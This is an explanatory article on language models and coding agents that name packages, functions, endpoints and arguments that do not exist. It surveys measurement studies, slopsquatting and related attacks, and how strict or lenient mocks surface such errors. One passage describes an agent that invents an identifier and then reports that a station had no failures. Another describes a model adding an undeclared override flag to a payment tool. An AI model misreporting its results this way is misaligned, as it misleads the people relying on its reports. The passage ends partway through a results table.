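# Coding agents that call packages, endpoints and parameters that do not exist

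## What counts as an invented package, endpoint or parameter

Language models that write code rely heavily on other people's libraries, web services and command-line tools. A model usually produces their names from memory, and it sometimes invents one. An invented name refers to a package, method, endpoint, tool or argument that did not exist when the model wrote the name. Researchers call these names "hallucinated".

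Packages have drawn most of the attention. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found that at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models, and 21.7% of those named by open-source models, did not exist. The models dated from early 2024, and in the study's scenario a person copies the model's suggestion into a terminal. A coding agent can install a package or send a web request itself, before anyone has read the name.

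### Packages, imports and endpoints

A package is a named bundle of reusable code, and a registry is a public store from which people install packages by name, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a developer types `pip install numpy`, the installer looks up exactly that name, then downloads and installs the package and whatever it depends on. *Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) points out that one such command can download hundreds of packages. Almost anyone can publish a package, and *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) describes uploads to these registries as anonymous and without rigorous oversight.

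Installing a package can mean running its code. When pip receives a source distribution (a package in unbuilt form), it builds the package by running Python code written by the package's author, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains. *PYSEC-2026-3721* (2026), an entry in the OSV vulnerability database about a separate flaw in pip, mentions in passing that installing a source distribution from an untrusted index is "already an unsafe operation that executes code during install time". Prebuilt packages skip the build, but their code still runs when a program imports them. npm long ran packages' installation scripts by default. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), that ended in July 2026 with npm version 12, which runs these scripts only if the project explicitly allows them. Without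 that permission, a malicious package's code runs in version 12 only when a program loads the package.

A Python package has a package name, which a developer gives the installer, and an import name, which appears in the code. The two usually match, but PyPI does not enforce any link between them. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* gives the example of Pillow, an image library installed with `pip install Pillow` and imported with `import PIL`. The two names are easy to confuse in error messages. In discussing the bare word "package", the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What's the difference between a distribution package and an import package?* notes that pip's "package not found" concerns the package name, while Python's "No module named" concerns the import name. An agent that copies the missing name from the Python error into an install command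 is guessing that the package name is the same.

An endpoint is an address at which a web service accepts requests, such as `/v1/invoices`, together with the fields those requests may contain. There is no central registry of endpoints, so the only way to confirm that one is real is to check the service itself, or its documentation if that is up to date.

### Agents and how developers train them

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, often called a harness, that lets it act. The model writes an action, the environment executes it, and the harness returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next action. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as the usual design. Many actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with arguments, such as `read_file` with a `path`. The model finds out which tools it has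 from a schema, a machine-readable description of each tool's name, arguments and argument types.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, including code. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. For code, the score often comes from running tests. The difference between these last two stages matters for invented names. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on examples gives the model no explicit signal about what it must not write, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback can make bad outputs less likely.

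### Five ways for a name to be wrong

The simplest case is a name that has never existed. Gao and colleagues give the example of `np.linear_regression(X, y)`, which calls a function that NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, does not have. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) gives a hypothetical example for tool calls, in which a model that has seen `delete_file` many times calls `wipe_disk`, a tool nobody defined.

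A name can also exist but belong to something else. Python code that uses a serial port contains `import serial`, but the package that provides this module is `pyserial`. PyPI also has an unrelated package called `serial`, which converts data between formats. An agent that runs `pip install serial` installs the wrong package without an error.

Some names that don't exist now were once correct. The data library pandas had a `DataFrame.append` method for years, until its maintainers removed it in version 2.0. A model that writes it today is repeating usage that was correct in much of its training text, so "invented" is a slightly unfair word for it, and the cause differs from that of `np.linear_regression`, which never existed. A deprecated function is a milder case because it still works, with a warning. Code can also call a function that is too new for the installed version, such as `torch.compile()`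 on a machine with a version of PyTorch older than 2.0.

A name also counts as invented if it exists elsewhere but isn't available to the agent. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests for this by asking a model for the current time in a particular village while giving it no tools, or by asking about the weather while giving it only a calculator. Many other systems have clock and weather tools, but a model that calls one in these tests is calling a tool that doesn't exist there.

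Finally, an agent may call a real function with a parameter that does not exist. In Iyer's example, an agent has a `transfer_funds` tool that takes an amount, and the model adds an `override` flag that is not in the schema.

Researchers define these cases differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, count a package as hallucinated if it does not exist in the target ecosystem, meaning the language's registry and standard library. *PackMonitor* (2026) also includes names that are incompatible with the ecosystem. Gao and colleagues use "code hallucination" far more broadly, to include writing a bubble sort when the user asked for a merge sort, even though every name in the program may be real.

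The definition in Shan and colleagues is the most precise, and it is relative to a particular machine at a particular moment. Take an action *a* in a state *s*, where the state covers the files, the available packages and the tools present just before the action runs. Let φ(*a*) be the set of conditions the action takes for granted, and let ψ(*p*, *s*) be a check of whether condition *p* holds in that state. The failures are then

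$$H(a,s)=\{\,p\in\varphi(a) : \psi(p,s)=\text{false}\,\}$$

and the call counts as hallucinated whenever this set is not empty. Under this rule a perfectly genuine package that nobody has installed in the agent's sandbox counts as a failure. So does a wrong file path. In the 9,595 failing calls that Shan and colleagues confirmed, file and directory errors made up 43.3%, unavailable imports or packages 24.5%, missing symbols or methods 17.5%, and violations of a tool's schema 12.7%. None of these shares is a rate of invented names in the narrower sense.

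The results also depend on how a checker treats standard library modules and when its copy of the registry was made. `os`, `math` and `json` ship with Python and appear in no registry, so a checker that consults only PyPI will count them as invented. Djire and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at up to 9.4 percentage points for Python. Spracklen and colleagues warn that once an attacker registers an invented name, a checker with a fresh copy of the registry will mark it correct, even though the model's guess is no better than before.

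Wrong values are a related problem. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats a parameter as hallucinated if the user never supplied its value, even when the agent guesses it correctly. This definition concerns the value the agent passes, so it can apply even when the parameter exists.

### How the error surfaces

Invented names are usually valid syntax, so nothing flags them until somebody installs the package or runs the code. The error then depends on which layer catches the mistake.

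| What is wrong | Example | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|
| No package of that name in the registry | `pip install` with an invented name | "No matching distribution found" |
| The package exists but is a different one | `pip install serial`, meaning `pyserial` | A successful install, then a missing attribute when the code runs |
| No such module on this machine | `import textual.src`, when the folder is `src/textual` | `ModuleNotFoundError` |
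| The module exists, the symbol does not | Importing `env` from a module that exports only `Env` | `ImportError`: cannot import name |
| The library no longer has the method | `df.append(row)` in pandas 2 | `AttributeError` |
| The function does not take the argument | `shutil.copy(a, b, overwrite=False)` | `TypeError`: unexpected keyword argument |
| No such endpoint | `/v1/invoice`, when the service has `/v1/invoices` | HTTP 404, "not found" |
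| The service checks for unknown fields | An undeclared `priority` field in the request | HTTP 422 or 400, often with the field's name |
| The service ignores unknown fields | The same `priority` field | HTTP 200 and a normal result |
| The harness did not offer the tool | A weather call from an agent with only a calculator | An error from the harness, if it checks names |

The same error can have several causes. Python raises `ModuleNotFoundError` whether a package does not exist, is not installed, or is in a different folder. A 404 can mean that the endpoint does not exist or that the requested record does not. An agent that treats every missing module as an uninstalled package will sometimes try to install a name that nobody has registered, or one registered by someone unrelated to the project.

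A silent failure is worse than an ambiguous error. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent analyzing manufacturing data that was asked about defects at a bonding station. The agent made up a plausible identifier for the station, the query matched zero rows, and the agent reported that the station had no failures on record. The agent invented a value rather than an argument, but an invented argument that is silently ignored causes the same problem, because the reply looks like success.

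### One call in three environments

Suppose an agent has to copy a draft over to a second file without destroying anything already there, and writes this line of Python:

`shutil.copy("draft.txt", "final.txt", overwrite=False)`

The function is real and belongs to Python's standard library. The `overwrite` argument is not. `shutil.copy` simply replaces an existing file.

When the call runs against the real library, Python raises a `TypeError` identifying `overwrite` as an unexpected keyword argument, and no file is copied. The error doesn't show how to correct the call. The simplest repair is to delete the argument, but the call then runs without an error and overwrites the old `final.txt`. A good repair first checks whether the file exists.

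Tests and training runs often replace the real tool with an emulated tool, whose replies come from a language model or from hand-written code. The hand-written kind is called a mock. Python's standard testing library has a function, `create_autospec`, that can build a mock with the same signature as the original function. This mock rejects `overwrite` with the same type of error, so the agent gets essentially the same information as it would from the real function, without putting a file at risk. An environment is strict if it returns the error the real service would give.

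A plain `Mock` object from the same library accepts any argument. If the test's author has set it to return `"final.txt"`, which the real function also returns after a copy, the call returns normally, the test passes, and nothing in the output shows the agent that the argument was invented. An environment is lenient if it answers an invalid call with a plausible result. A language model simulating a tool can also be lenient, by writing the reply that a valid call would have received.

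How strict a mock is depends partly on how closely it copies the original. In the web library `requests`, the function `requests.get` has an outer signature that accepts arbitrary keyword arguments. It passes them to an inner function, which rejects any it does not support. A mock that copies only the outer signature will accept `requests.get(url, retries=3)`, but the real library raises a `TypeError`.

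Iyer makes a similar distinction for live agents. A strict executor rejects every unknown tool name, while a "fail-open" one executes any call that no safeguard has explicitly refused. Iyer treats fail-open as the normal setting for unguarded systems and describes hallucinated calls as taking effect in the real world. This seems overstated for a wholly invented tool such as `wipe_disk`, because there is usually no code for the executor to run. The concern is much stronger when an agent adds an undeclared argument to a real tool, because a payment tool, for example, can still transfer money whether or not its code reads that argument.

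### Slopsquatting and the older attacks it resembles

Slopsquatting means registering a package under a name that models invent, so that people or agents who trust the model install it. Spracklen and colleagues describe an attacker who asks a model for code, finds a package in the answer that does not exist, publishes malicious code under that name, and waits for the model to give the same name to someone else.

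Typosquatting exploits human typing errors. The attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package, such as `experss` for the web framework `express`. Neupane and colleagues studied 1,232 documented attacks that relied on confusing names and sorted them into 13 categories, which include reordered words (`nmap-python` for `python-nmap`) and substitutions of similar meaning as well as typing errors. All these attacks depend on the victim confusing the fake with a real package, whereas an invented name doesn't have to resemble one. The security company Socket, summarizing the data of Spracklen and colleagues, reports that only 13% of the invented names were one-character slips from a real one and that nearly half bore little resemblance to any real package, so a filter that looks for near-misspellings of popular packages would miss most of them.

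In dependency confusion, the package name is correct, but the installer fetches the package from the wrong registry. Suppose a company keeps an internal package, `billing-core` version 1.4, on a private registry. An attacker who learns the name publishes `billing-core` version 99.0 on the public registry. An installer that checks both registries and prefers the higher version number then fetches the attacker's copy. The security researcher Alex Birsan made the technique widely known in 2021. The usual defense is to configure the installer with a list of which registry each internal name must come from. This doesn't protect against a name that a model has made up, because the name isn't on any company's list.

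## How often models name packages that do not exist

Researchers usually measure how often a model invents package names by giving it thousands of coding requests, collecting the package names in its replies, and looking up each one in a registry. The results depend heavily on how they collect the names and on whether they divide by package references or by replies. The mention-level rate is the share of package references that are invented. The generation-level rate is the share of replies that contain at least one invented package. A model that names many packages per reply can have a low mention-level rate and a high generation-level rate.

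### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues found that 5.2% of the package mentions by commercial models and 21.7% of those by open-source models named packages that do not exist. The commercial models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, all from OpenAI. The 13 open-source models, which anyone could download, included several sizes of CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. The researchers ran the open-source models in quantized form, which stores a model's internal numbers at lower precision to save memory. They expected this to have a negligible effect on accuracy.

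Each model answered about 19,200 prompts per language. Half were popular questions from Stack Overflow. For the other half, the researchers had another language model, Llama 2, turn the description of each of the most downloaded packages on PyPI and npm into a coding task.

Code does not reliably show which packages it needs, because an import statement contains the import name, which can differ from the package name. The researchers therefore collected package names in three ways. They searched the replies for `pip install` and `npm install` commands, which appeared in 7% of the output. They showed each model its own code and asked which packages it required. They also gave the model the original request again and asked which packages would help with it. Spracklen and colleagues explain in their later summary that they were imitating a user who runs the code, sees an error about a missing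 module, and asks the model for advice.

The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 distinct names, 81% of which came from only one model. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and the smallest DeepSeek Coder had the lowest among open models, at 13.63%. The rate was 21.3% for JavaScript and 15.8% for Python. An earlier blog post by the researcher Lanyado reported rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, whereas Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05%. Such a large difference probably has more to do with the prompts and how packages were counted than with the models.

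To test whether models invent package names at random, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and sent each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the model gave the same invented name all ten times, and in 39% it never gave that name again. In the other 18%, the name came back in some of the ten runs. An attacker can therefore find stable names by repeating prompts. The 43% covers only prompts that had already produced an invented package, so it does not measure how often ordinary requests lead to a stable invented name.

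Reducing the randomness of the output did not remove the problem. Temperature, which controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word fragment, made only a small difference to the OpenAI models' rates of naming nonexistent packages when set between 0 and 1. Above 1 the rates rose steeply, reaching 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4 at the maximum of 2. Settings that discard unlikely word fragments slightly raised the average rate. This fits the repetition test, since a name that returns ten times out of ten is probably the model's most likely answer to that prompt.

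The rate of invented packages was about 10% higher for questions and packages that had become popular in 2023 than for older ones. Models that used a wider variety of packages also invented more packages. When the researchers asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek answered correctly more than 75% of the time, including for names from their own earlier output, while CodeLlama called most names valid.

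### Five newer models and a live registry check

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sent the same prompts to five newer models in late April 2026: DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across 199,840 replies, the models' mention-level rates ranged from 3.63% to 5.02%, and their generation-level rates from 2.15% to 3.39%. The replies contained 2,282 distinct invented names, and all five models produced 104 of them. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with downloadable weights, had a mention-level rate of 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models in the 2024 data does not appear here.

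These numbers, from the fourth version of the paper (November 2026), replace the mention-level rates of 4.62% to 6.10% in earlier versions. Those versions compared names with package lists from 2025, which were already out of date when the models replied. For the fourth, Churilov looked up every remaining candidate in the live registries, using two separate methods for each registry, and repeated the whole check the next day. A name counted as absent only if both methods returned "not found" in both rounds. Churilov classed a name as "unknown", not invented, if the methods disagreed.

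Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's reply. A name counted as real only if the package already existed when the model replied. Packages for 25 of the names were created later, so those names still counted as invented.

Every model's rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions went from 1,394 to 1,098, a drop of 296:

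| Why the mention no longer counted | Mentions |
|---|---|
| It was the import name of a real package | 189 |
| The package already existed when the model replied | 51 |
| No registry would accept the name, for example because it contains a space | 44 |
| The check could not settle whether the package existed | 11 |
| It was a spelling variant of an existing package | 1 |

The largest correction for all five models was for import names that differ from package names. A checker that looks for a package with exactly the imported name flags these imports even when the code is correct. Churilov removed them using a published mapping from import names to package names, but kept a name as a candidate if it also appeared in an install command, because an installer fetches whatever package has that exact name. The mapping covers only about 1,157 common import names, so the corrected count still includes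 some valid Python imports of less common libraries.

Churilov, an independent researcher working alone, wrote down the rules for the new check before the first lookup and published a log of later changes. The timestamps come from a private repository, so outsiders cannot verify them. Churilov also reports being unable to reproduce the exact rates in the earlier versions from the stored data, even with the earlier method, though the differences were small. The corrected figures are better to use, but nobody else has repeated the work yet.

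The paper concludes that the newer models are level with the best commercial models of 2024, but the two studies collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues obtained about 3.9 names per code sample, mostly by asking the models for lists of packages. Churilov obtained about 0.7 per reply (calculated from the published rates), taken from import statements and install commands in the replies themselves. A model asked for a list may give less familiar names than it would use in a program. If so, the 2024 models would have scored better under the 2026 method, and the newer models may not have improved at all. The leftover import names bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because they raise the 2026 rates for Python. The data support a rough estimate that a few percent of package mentions are invented in both periods, but not a precise trend.

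### Two rates from the same replies

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention-level rate of the five models and the lowest generation-level rate. Churilov counted 982 invented mentions in its 39,969 replies. A mention-level rate of 5.02% implies that the model referred to packages about 19,560 times in all, and a generation-level rate of 2.15% implies that about 859 replies contained at least one invention:

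$$\frac{982}{19{,}560}\approx 5.02\% \qquad\qquad \frac{859}{39{,}969}\approx 2.15\%$$

On average, each affected reply contained 1.14 invented mentions, so most probably contained just one.

The denominator of the second fraction includes the replies in which the model declined or returned no usable code. GPT-5.4-mini did this for 31.51% of the prompts, or about 12,590 times. Such a reply cannot contain an invented package, but it still counts as a reply. Without these refusals, the denominator shrinks to about 27,375:

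$$\frac{859}{27{,}375}\approx 3.1\%$$

The same calculation for the other models changes the order. In the table, the last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused | Invented share of mentions | Share of all replies with an invention | Share of non-refused replies with an invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
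| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini drops from first place to third when refusals are excluded. Its original lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 was not statistically significant. It still ranks better by reply than by mention, partly because it names fewer packages and so has fewer chances to make a mistake in each reply. When it does not refuse, it names about 0.7 packages per reply, compared with about 1.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

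Removing the refusals does not make the comparison completely fair either. GPT-5.4-mini may have declined an unusual selection of prompts, and Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. Some refusals may also have been sensible, because Spracklen and colleagues deliberately left Stack Overflow questions in the prompt set that did not call for code. The last column is the most useful for estimating how often to expect trouble from a model that does write code. The mention-level rate is better for estimating how reliable a single package name is.

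### Python, JavaScript and the type of prompt

In 2024, models invented packages more often in JavaScript than in Python. In Churilov's data, the reverse is true for every model, with the share of package mentions that are invented 2.34 to 3.47 percentage points higher in Python. The gap is proportionally larger when measured by reply. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, invented a package in 4.15% of its Python replies and 0.69% of its JavaScript replies.

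Churilov suggests that Python's naming is harder to learn because it mixes underscores, hyphens and dots, and package names often differ from import names. Churilov also argues that confusion over import names can't explain the reversal, since the reversal remains after the correction. But this argument is weakened by the fact that the correction is incomplete and the errors it leaves behind affect only Python. The search for install commands could also miss JavaScript packages named in the surrounding text, because it looked for `npm install` only inside code blocks but for `pip install` anywhere in a reply. Python may well be worse for these models, but the true gap could be smaller than the measured one.

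The prompts made as much difference as the language. Prompts that a language model had written from package descriptions led to more inventions than Stack Overflow questions did, for every model tested. Across the five models, the mention-level rates were:

| Source of the prompts | Older topics | Topics popular in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | 2.28% | 3.10% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 4.79% | 5.44% |

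Churilov tentatively takes this as a sign that the synthetic tasks are less like the models' training data. A simpler explanation is that each synthetic task began as the description of a particular package, so it tends to ask for something a specialized library does, while many Stack Overflow questions need no library.

The difference between the columns is harder to explain. In the 2024 study, topics from 2023 were recent enough that the models might have seen little about them. By 2026 those topics were about three years old and all five models still did worse on them, so a lack of up-to-date training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The newer packages may have less written about them, even after three years.

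### When the checker mistakes the standard library for an invention

A registry lookup can reject valid standard library modules such as `os`, as well as import names, because they are missing from PyPI. Djire and colleagues measured the effect on eight small open models with between one and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They asked each model to recommend packages for 1,000 tasks per language and compared the answers with registry lists from March 2026.

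With the models' ordinary settings, checking against PyPI alone gave a mention-level rate of 32.3% for Python. Adding the standard library to the list of valid names reduced it to 24.7%. The models had named almost 80,000 Python packages, so about 6,000 mentions of standard library modules had been wrongly counted as nonexistent packages, nearly a quarter of the original count. For Ruby, the same correction lowered the rate only from 40.4% to 38.2%.

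Earlier Python figures are not necessarily too high by a quarter. Djire and colleagues calculated the error for their own models and prompt, which demanded a bare list of packages. A small model filling such a list can easily include a standard-library module such as `os`. Churilov also checked for standard-library modules and found none among the names that the earlier versions had counted as inventions, so the correction changed nothing in that study. It is unclear how much it would change the figures from Spracklen and colleagues, who also asked for lists.

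### Small models, Rust and Go

Even after the correction, the small models invented far more names than the five in Churilov's study. Across four languages, their mention-level rates ran from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Within the same family, larger versions had lower rates. Gemma's rate fell from 38.2% with one billion parameters to 18.4% with four billion, and Qwen's fell from 47.9% with 1.5 billion to 27.6% with 3 billion. Djire and colleagues cite a similar pattern in *Importing Phantoms* (2025), by Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, where rates varied with model size as well as with programming language and how specific the prompt was. Churilov describes that paper's rates as comparable, for a partly overlapping set of models.

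A few very long answers can dominate a rate calculated across all package mentions. On Rust tasks, the small Qwen model named almost 11 packages per prompt, and 63.1% of those names were invented. When Djire and colleagues instead calculated the invented share for each prompt and averaged the results, the figure was 39.8%. The model was most likely to invent names when it wrote long lists.

Adding up the study's counts for all eight models gives rates of 24.7% for Python, 28.4% for JavaScript, 38.2% for Ruby and 43.6% for Rust. Python's rate is lower than JavaScript's here, but it was higher for the newer commercial models. Three of the eight models had a higher rate for Python, four had a higher rate for JavaScript, and one had the same rate for both. The reversal that Churilov found may depend on which models were tested, or on whether the package names came from asking for a list or from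 reading imports in code.

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave six large models 2,794 Rust tasks and extracted 48,494 references to crates (Rust packages) from the code the models wrote. Of these references, 22.23% matched no crate on the researchers' list, which included the standard library and many alternative crate names. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.90%. The commercial models did slightly worse on average than the open ones.

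Unlike Djire and colleagues, the Rust researchers found no clear effect of model size. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model, with half a billion parameters, had a rate of 20.41%, and the largest, with 32 billion, had a rate of 20.07%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference either. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little Rust for extra parameters to help.

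Another explanation is that the count includes a lot of ordinary Rust code. According to Zheng and colleagues, 45.47% of the invented crate names were real modules that the code had treated as crates, such as `thread`, which belongs to the standard library. They attribute this to code that uses a module without importing it first. But `thread::spawn` is correct Rust if `use std::thread;` comes earlier in the file, and the study's text patterns for finding crate names would match it either way. Five of the ten most frequent invented names also look strange. `trefcell`, `tu32` and `thashset` resemble the common Rust types `RefCell`, `u32` and `HashSet` with a stray "t" in front, which may be left over from `\t`, the code for a tab. Weak and strong models both write these types all the time, so counting errors like these would explain why size and temperature seemed not to matter.

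If misplaced modules make up the same share of the main results, leaving them out would reduce the rate from 22% to about 12%. Some of the remaining names would still be doubtful. In the study, 86.48% of the other invented names were within five character edits of a real crate, such as `httpresponse` for `http-response`, but `httpresponse` could equally be the type name `HttpResponse` in lower case. Five edits is also a generous limit for a large registry. Churilov dropped even a two-edit limit for PyPI and npm because most of the names shared by all five models fell within it.

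An invented crate in Rust source code also carries less immediate risk than a `pip install` command. Zheng and colleagues point out that Cargo, Rust's package manager, downloads a crate only if the project's `Cargo.toml` file lists it. The build fails unless a person or agent adds the missing crate to that file.

Go's install commands take the web address of the code. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examines the shell commands for Go written by Qwen's original code models and by quantized versions that fit on an ordinary computer. It counts a package as invented if its address cannot be reached over the network. A user could run these commands directly, so they are closer to the real danger than import statements are. However, a temporary server failure can make a real package count as invented. Churilov avoided this error by repeating the lookups and putting unclear responses in a separate category.

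### What single replies leave out

All these rates describe what a model writes before anything has tested it. The five models in Churilov's study could not search a registry, read documentation or run their code, and the paper says it excludes agents that retrieve information. A coding agent might look up a package and never write the wrong name, or it might write the name, see the installation fail, and try another invented one. A mention-level rate of 4% therefore does not mean that 4% of an agent's installations involve an invented package.

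The prompts may also make the newer models look better than they are. Spracklen and colleagues published them in January 2025, so developers could have included them in the training data of models tested in 2026. Churilov reused the prompts unchanged to match the earlier study and did not try any new ones. Djire and colleagues used newer tasks, but tested only small models on them.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) examines Python and JavaScript code from real users' conversations with chatbots. It compares the module names with the PyPI and npm lists, and uses a model with web search and a manual review to catch mistakes. None of the names that appeared in hundreds of code samples were invented. The study's test of newer models is less helpful for estimating a general rate, because it used only prompts that had previously led to code with security flaws.

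There is also no recent figure for how often models repeat an invented name. Churilov collected only one reply per prompt from each model, so the finding that 43% of invented names reappeared every time a prompt was repeated still comes from models of 2023 and 2024. It is also unclear which version of DeepSeek was tested, because the service was nominally running V3.2 but some of its responses were labeled as coming from a V4 model.

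Finally, the search for package names covered only some of the ways a program can request them. Churilov recorded only the first package after `pip install`, so in `pip install requests flask made-up-name`, the invented package would be missed unless the code also imports it. The search did not cover requirements files, which list a project's packages for later installation, or commands for other installers such as `uv`, `poetry`, `yarn` and `pnpm`.

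## Invented methods, endpoints and arguments in code and tool calls

To find an invented method or argument, a checker needs the signature of each function (its name and the arguments it accepts) or the specification of the web service that the code calls. A package registry is not enough, because it lists only packages.

Ordinary coding tests reveal little about these mistakes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, examined 3,120 programs that models had written for two widely used benchmarks. For every model, the most common hallucination was code that contradicted the task description rather than facts about the world, such as which functions exist. Many tasks in such benchmarks are self-contained puzzles, like computing a number sequence, and need few outside libraries. To measure invented calls, researchers have had to write tasks that require a particular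 function or endpoint.

### Common and rare cloud functions

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called CloudAPIBench. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions or endpoints that software offers to other programs. CloudAPIBench has 622 Python tasks, each requiring one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud libraries. The prompt imports the library, sets up a client object, describes the goal in a comment (for example, adding a user to a group), and ends at `response = client.`, leaving the model to supply the function name and arguments.

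The researchers counted how often each function's name appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code used to train models. They called a function rare if its name appeared at most 10 times and common if it appeared more than 100 times. To check answers, they wrote a stub for each function, an empty function with the same signature. A call was valid if Python could match its arguments to the stub, so an unknown argument or a missing required one made it invalid. They did not run the calls in the cloud or check whether the argument values made sense.

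The table shows the largest model from each family. The last column is calculated from the study's breakdown of errors on rare functions.

| Model | Valid calls, common functions | Valid calls, rare functions | Rare-function tasks where the model called a nonexistent function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 38.6% | 33% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 34.8% | 35% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 87.8% | 32.2% | 40% |
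| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 24.7% | 42% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.8% | 12.4% | 47% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date. The gap between common and rare functions is more likely to have lasted. GPT-4o solved about 90% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, but failed on most of the rare functions.

On rare functions, between 53% and 59% of each model's invalid calls named a function that does not exist. Another 24% to 35% named the right function but invented an argument or left out a required one. The rest called a real function that did something else. The rate of invalid calls therefore overstates how often the models invented function names.

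Some invented names closely follow the wording of the task. Asked in a comment to get the latest upgrade details for a "compose deployment" on Azure, CodeGemma called `get_latest_upgrade_details` instead of the real function, `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. In another task, it chose the correct Amazon function, `complete_lifecycle_action`, and three of the four arguments it passed were correct, but it named the fourth `LifecycleHookToken` instead of `LifecycleActionToken`. This function was in the common group, so a model can get an argument name wrong even in a familiar function.

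The frequency groups are approximate. The researchers counted matching function names in files that appeared to concern Amazon or Azure, a method they acknowledge is imperfect. They also assumed that The Stack v2 resembles the other models' training data. But they balanced the number of required arguments within each group, which makes it less likely that rare functions were harder to call for that reason.

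### What documentation did to the error rate

One remedy is to show the model the documentation. Jain and colleagues had the model write a first attempt, searched for the function name it used, added the results to the prompt, and asked the model to try again.

In one experiment, the search was set up to always find the right page. StarCoder2-3B, a small model, made valid calls on 41.8% of all tasks without help. The function's name alone raised that to 52.7%, a list of its required and optional arguments to 86.8%, and the full documentation to 88.8%. The argument list provided most of the benefit with about 53 tokens (word fragments) on average, compared with 685 for the full documentation.

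To simulate searches that sometimes return the wrong page, Jain and colleagues gave GPT-4o one documentation page that was correct half the time. Its rate of valid calls rose from 38.6% to 47.9% on rare functions, but fell from 78.7% to 53.3% on the middle group and from 93.7% to 54.6% on common functions. They attribute the drop to distraction by irrelevant text. But all three results are close to 50%, which is roughly what one would expect if GPT-4o called whichever function it was shown. If so, many of the new errors were calls to real functions that did not fit the task, and the documentation may have reduced invented calls even as it lowered the overall score.

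Retrieving documentation only when the model seemed to need it avoided most of the damage. The program searched only if the model's first attempt named a function missing from an index of real functions, or if the model assigned a probability below 0.8 to any fragment of the function's name. With this rule, GPT-4o reached 94.1% on common functions and 55.4% on rare ones. It received documentation for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones.

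The index alone was less effective. With it, StarCoder2-3B still scored 85.4% on common functions but only 36.0% on rare ones, compared with 46.1% when the program always searched. An index can detect a nonexistent function such as `get_latest_upgrade_details`, but not a misnamed argument or a real function used for the wrong purpose. The probability check catches some of these cases, but it can also miss inventions because a model can be highly confident and wrong, as Gao and colleagues warn in their review.

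### Invented endpoints and request fields

A web request has more parts to get wrong than an ordinary function call. The code has to combine a web address with the right HTTP method (such as GET to read data or POST to create something) and put each field where it belongs, in the address, the headers or the body. Most web services describe these rules in a machine-readable specification, usually in the OpenAPI format.

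In *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025) tested models' recall of such rules. Their benchmark, WAPIIBench, has 395 tasks in JavaScript, one for each endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the tasks from the official specifications, and the researchers read all of them and corrected 58. The prompts named the service and described the task but included no documentation.

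Each model did the tasks in two forms. In one, it chose the address, method and arguments itself. In the other, the prompt gave the correct address and method, and the model only had to fill in the arguments. A mock environment intercepted each request before it left the computer. The researchers compared the request with both the expected answer and the specification, so they could distinguish an endpoint that existed but was wrong for the task from one that did not exist.

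| Model | Invented addresses, when the model chose the address | Invented share of arguments, correct address given | Calls that broke the specification, correct address given | Fully correct calls, correct address given |
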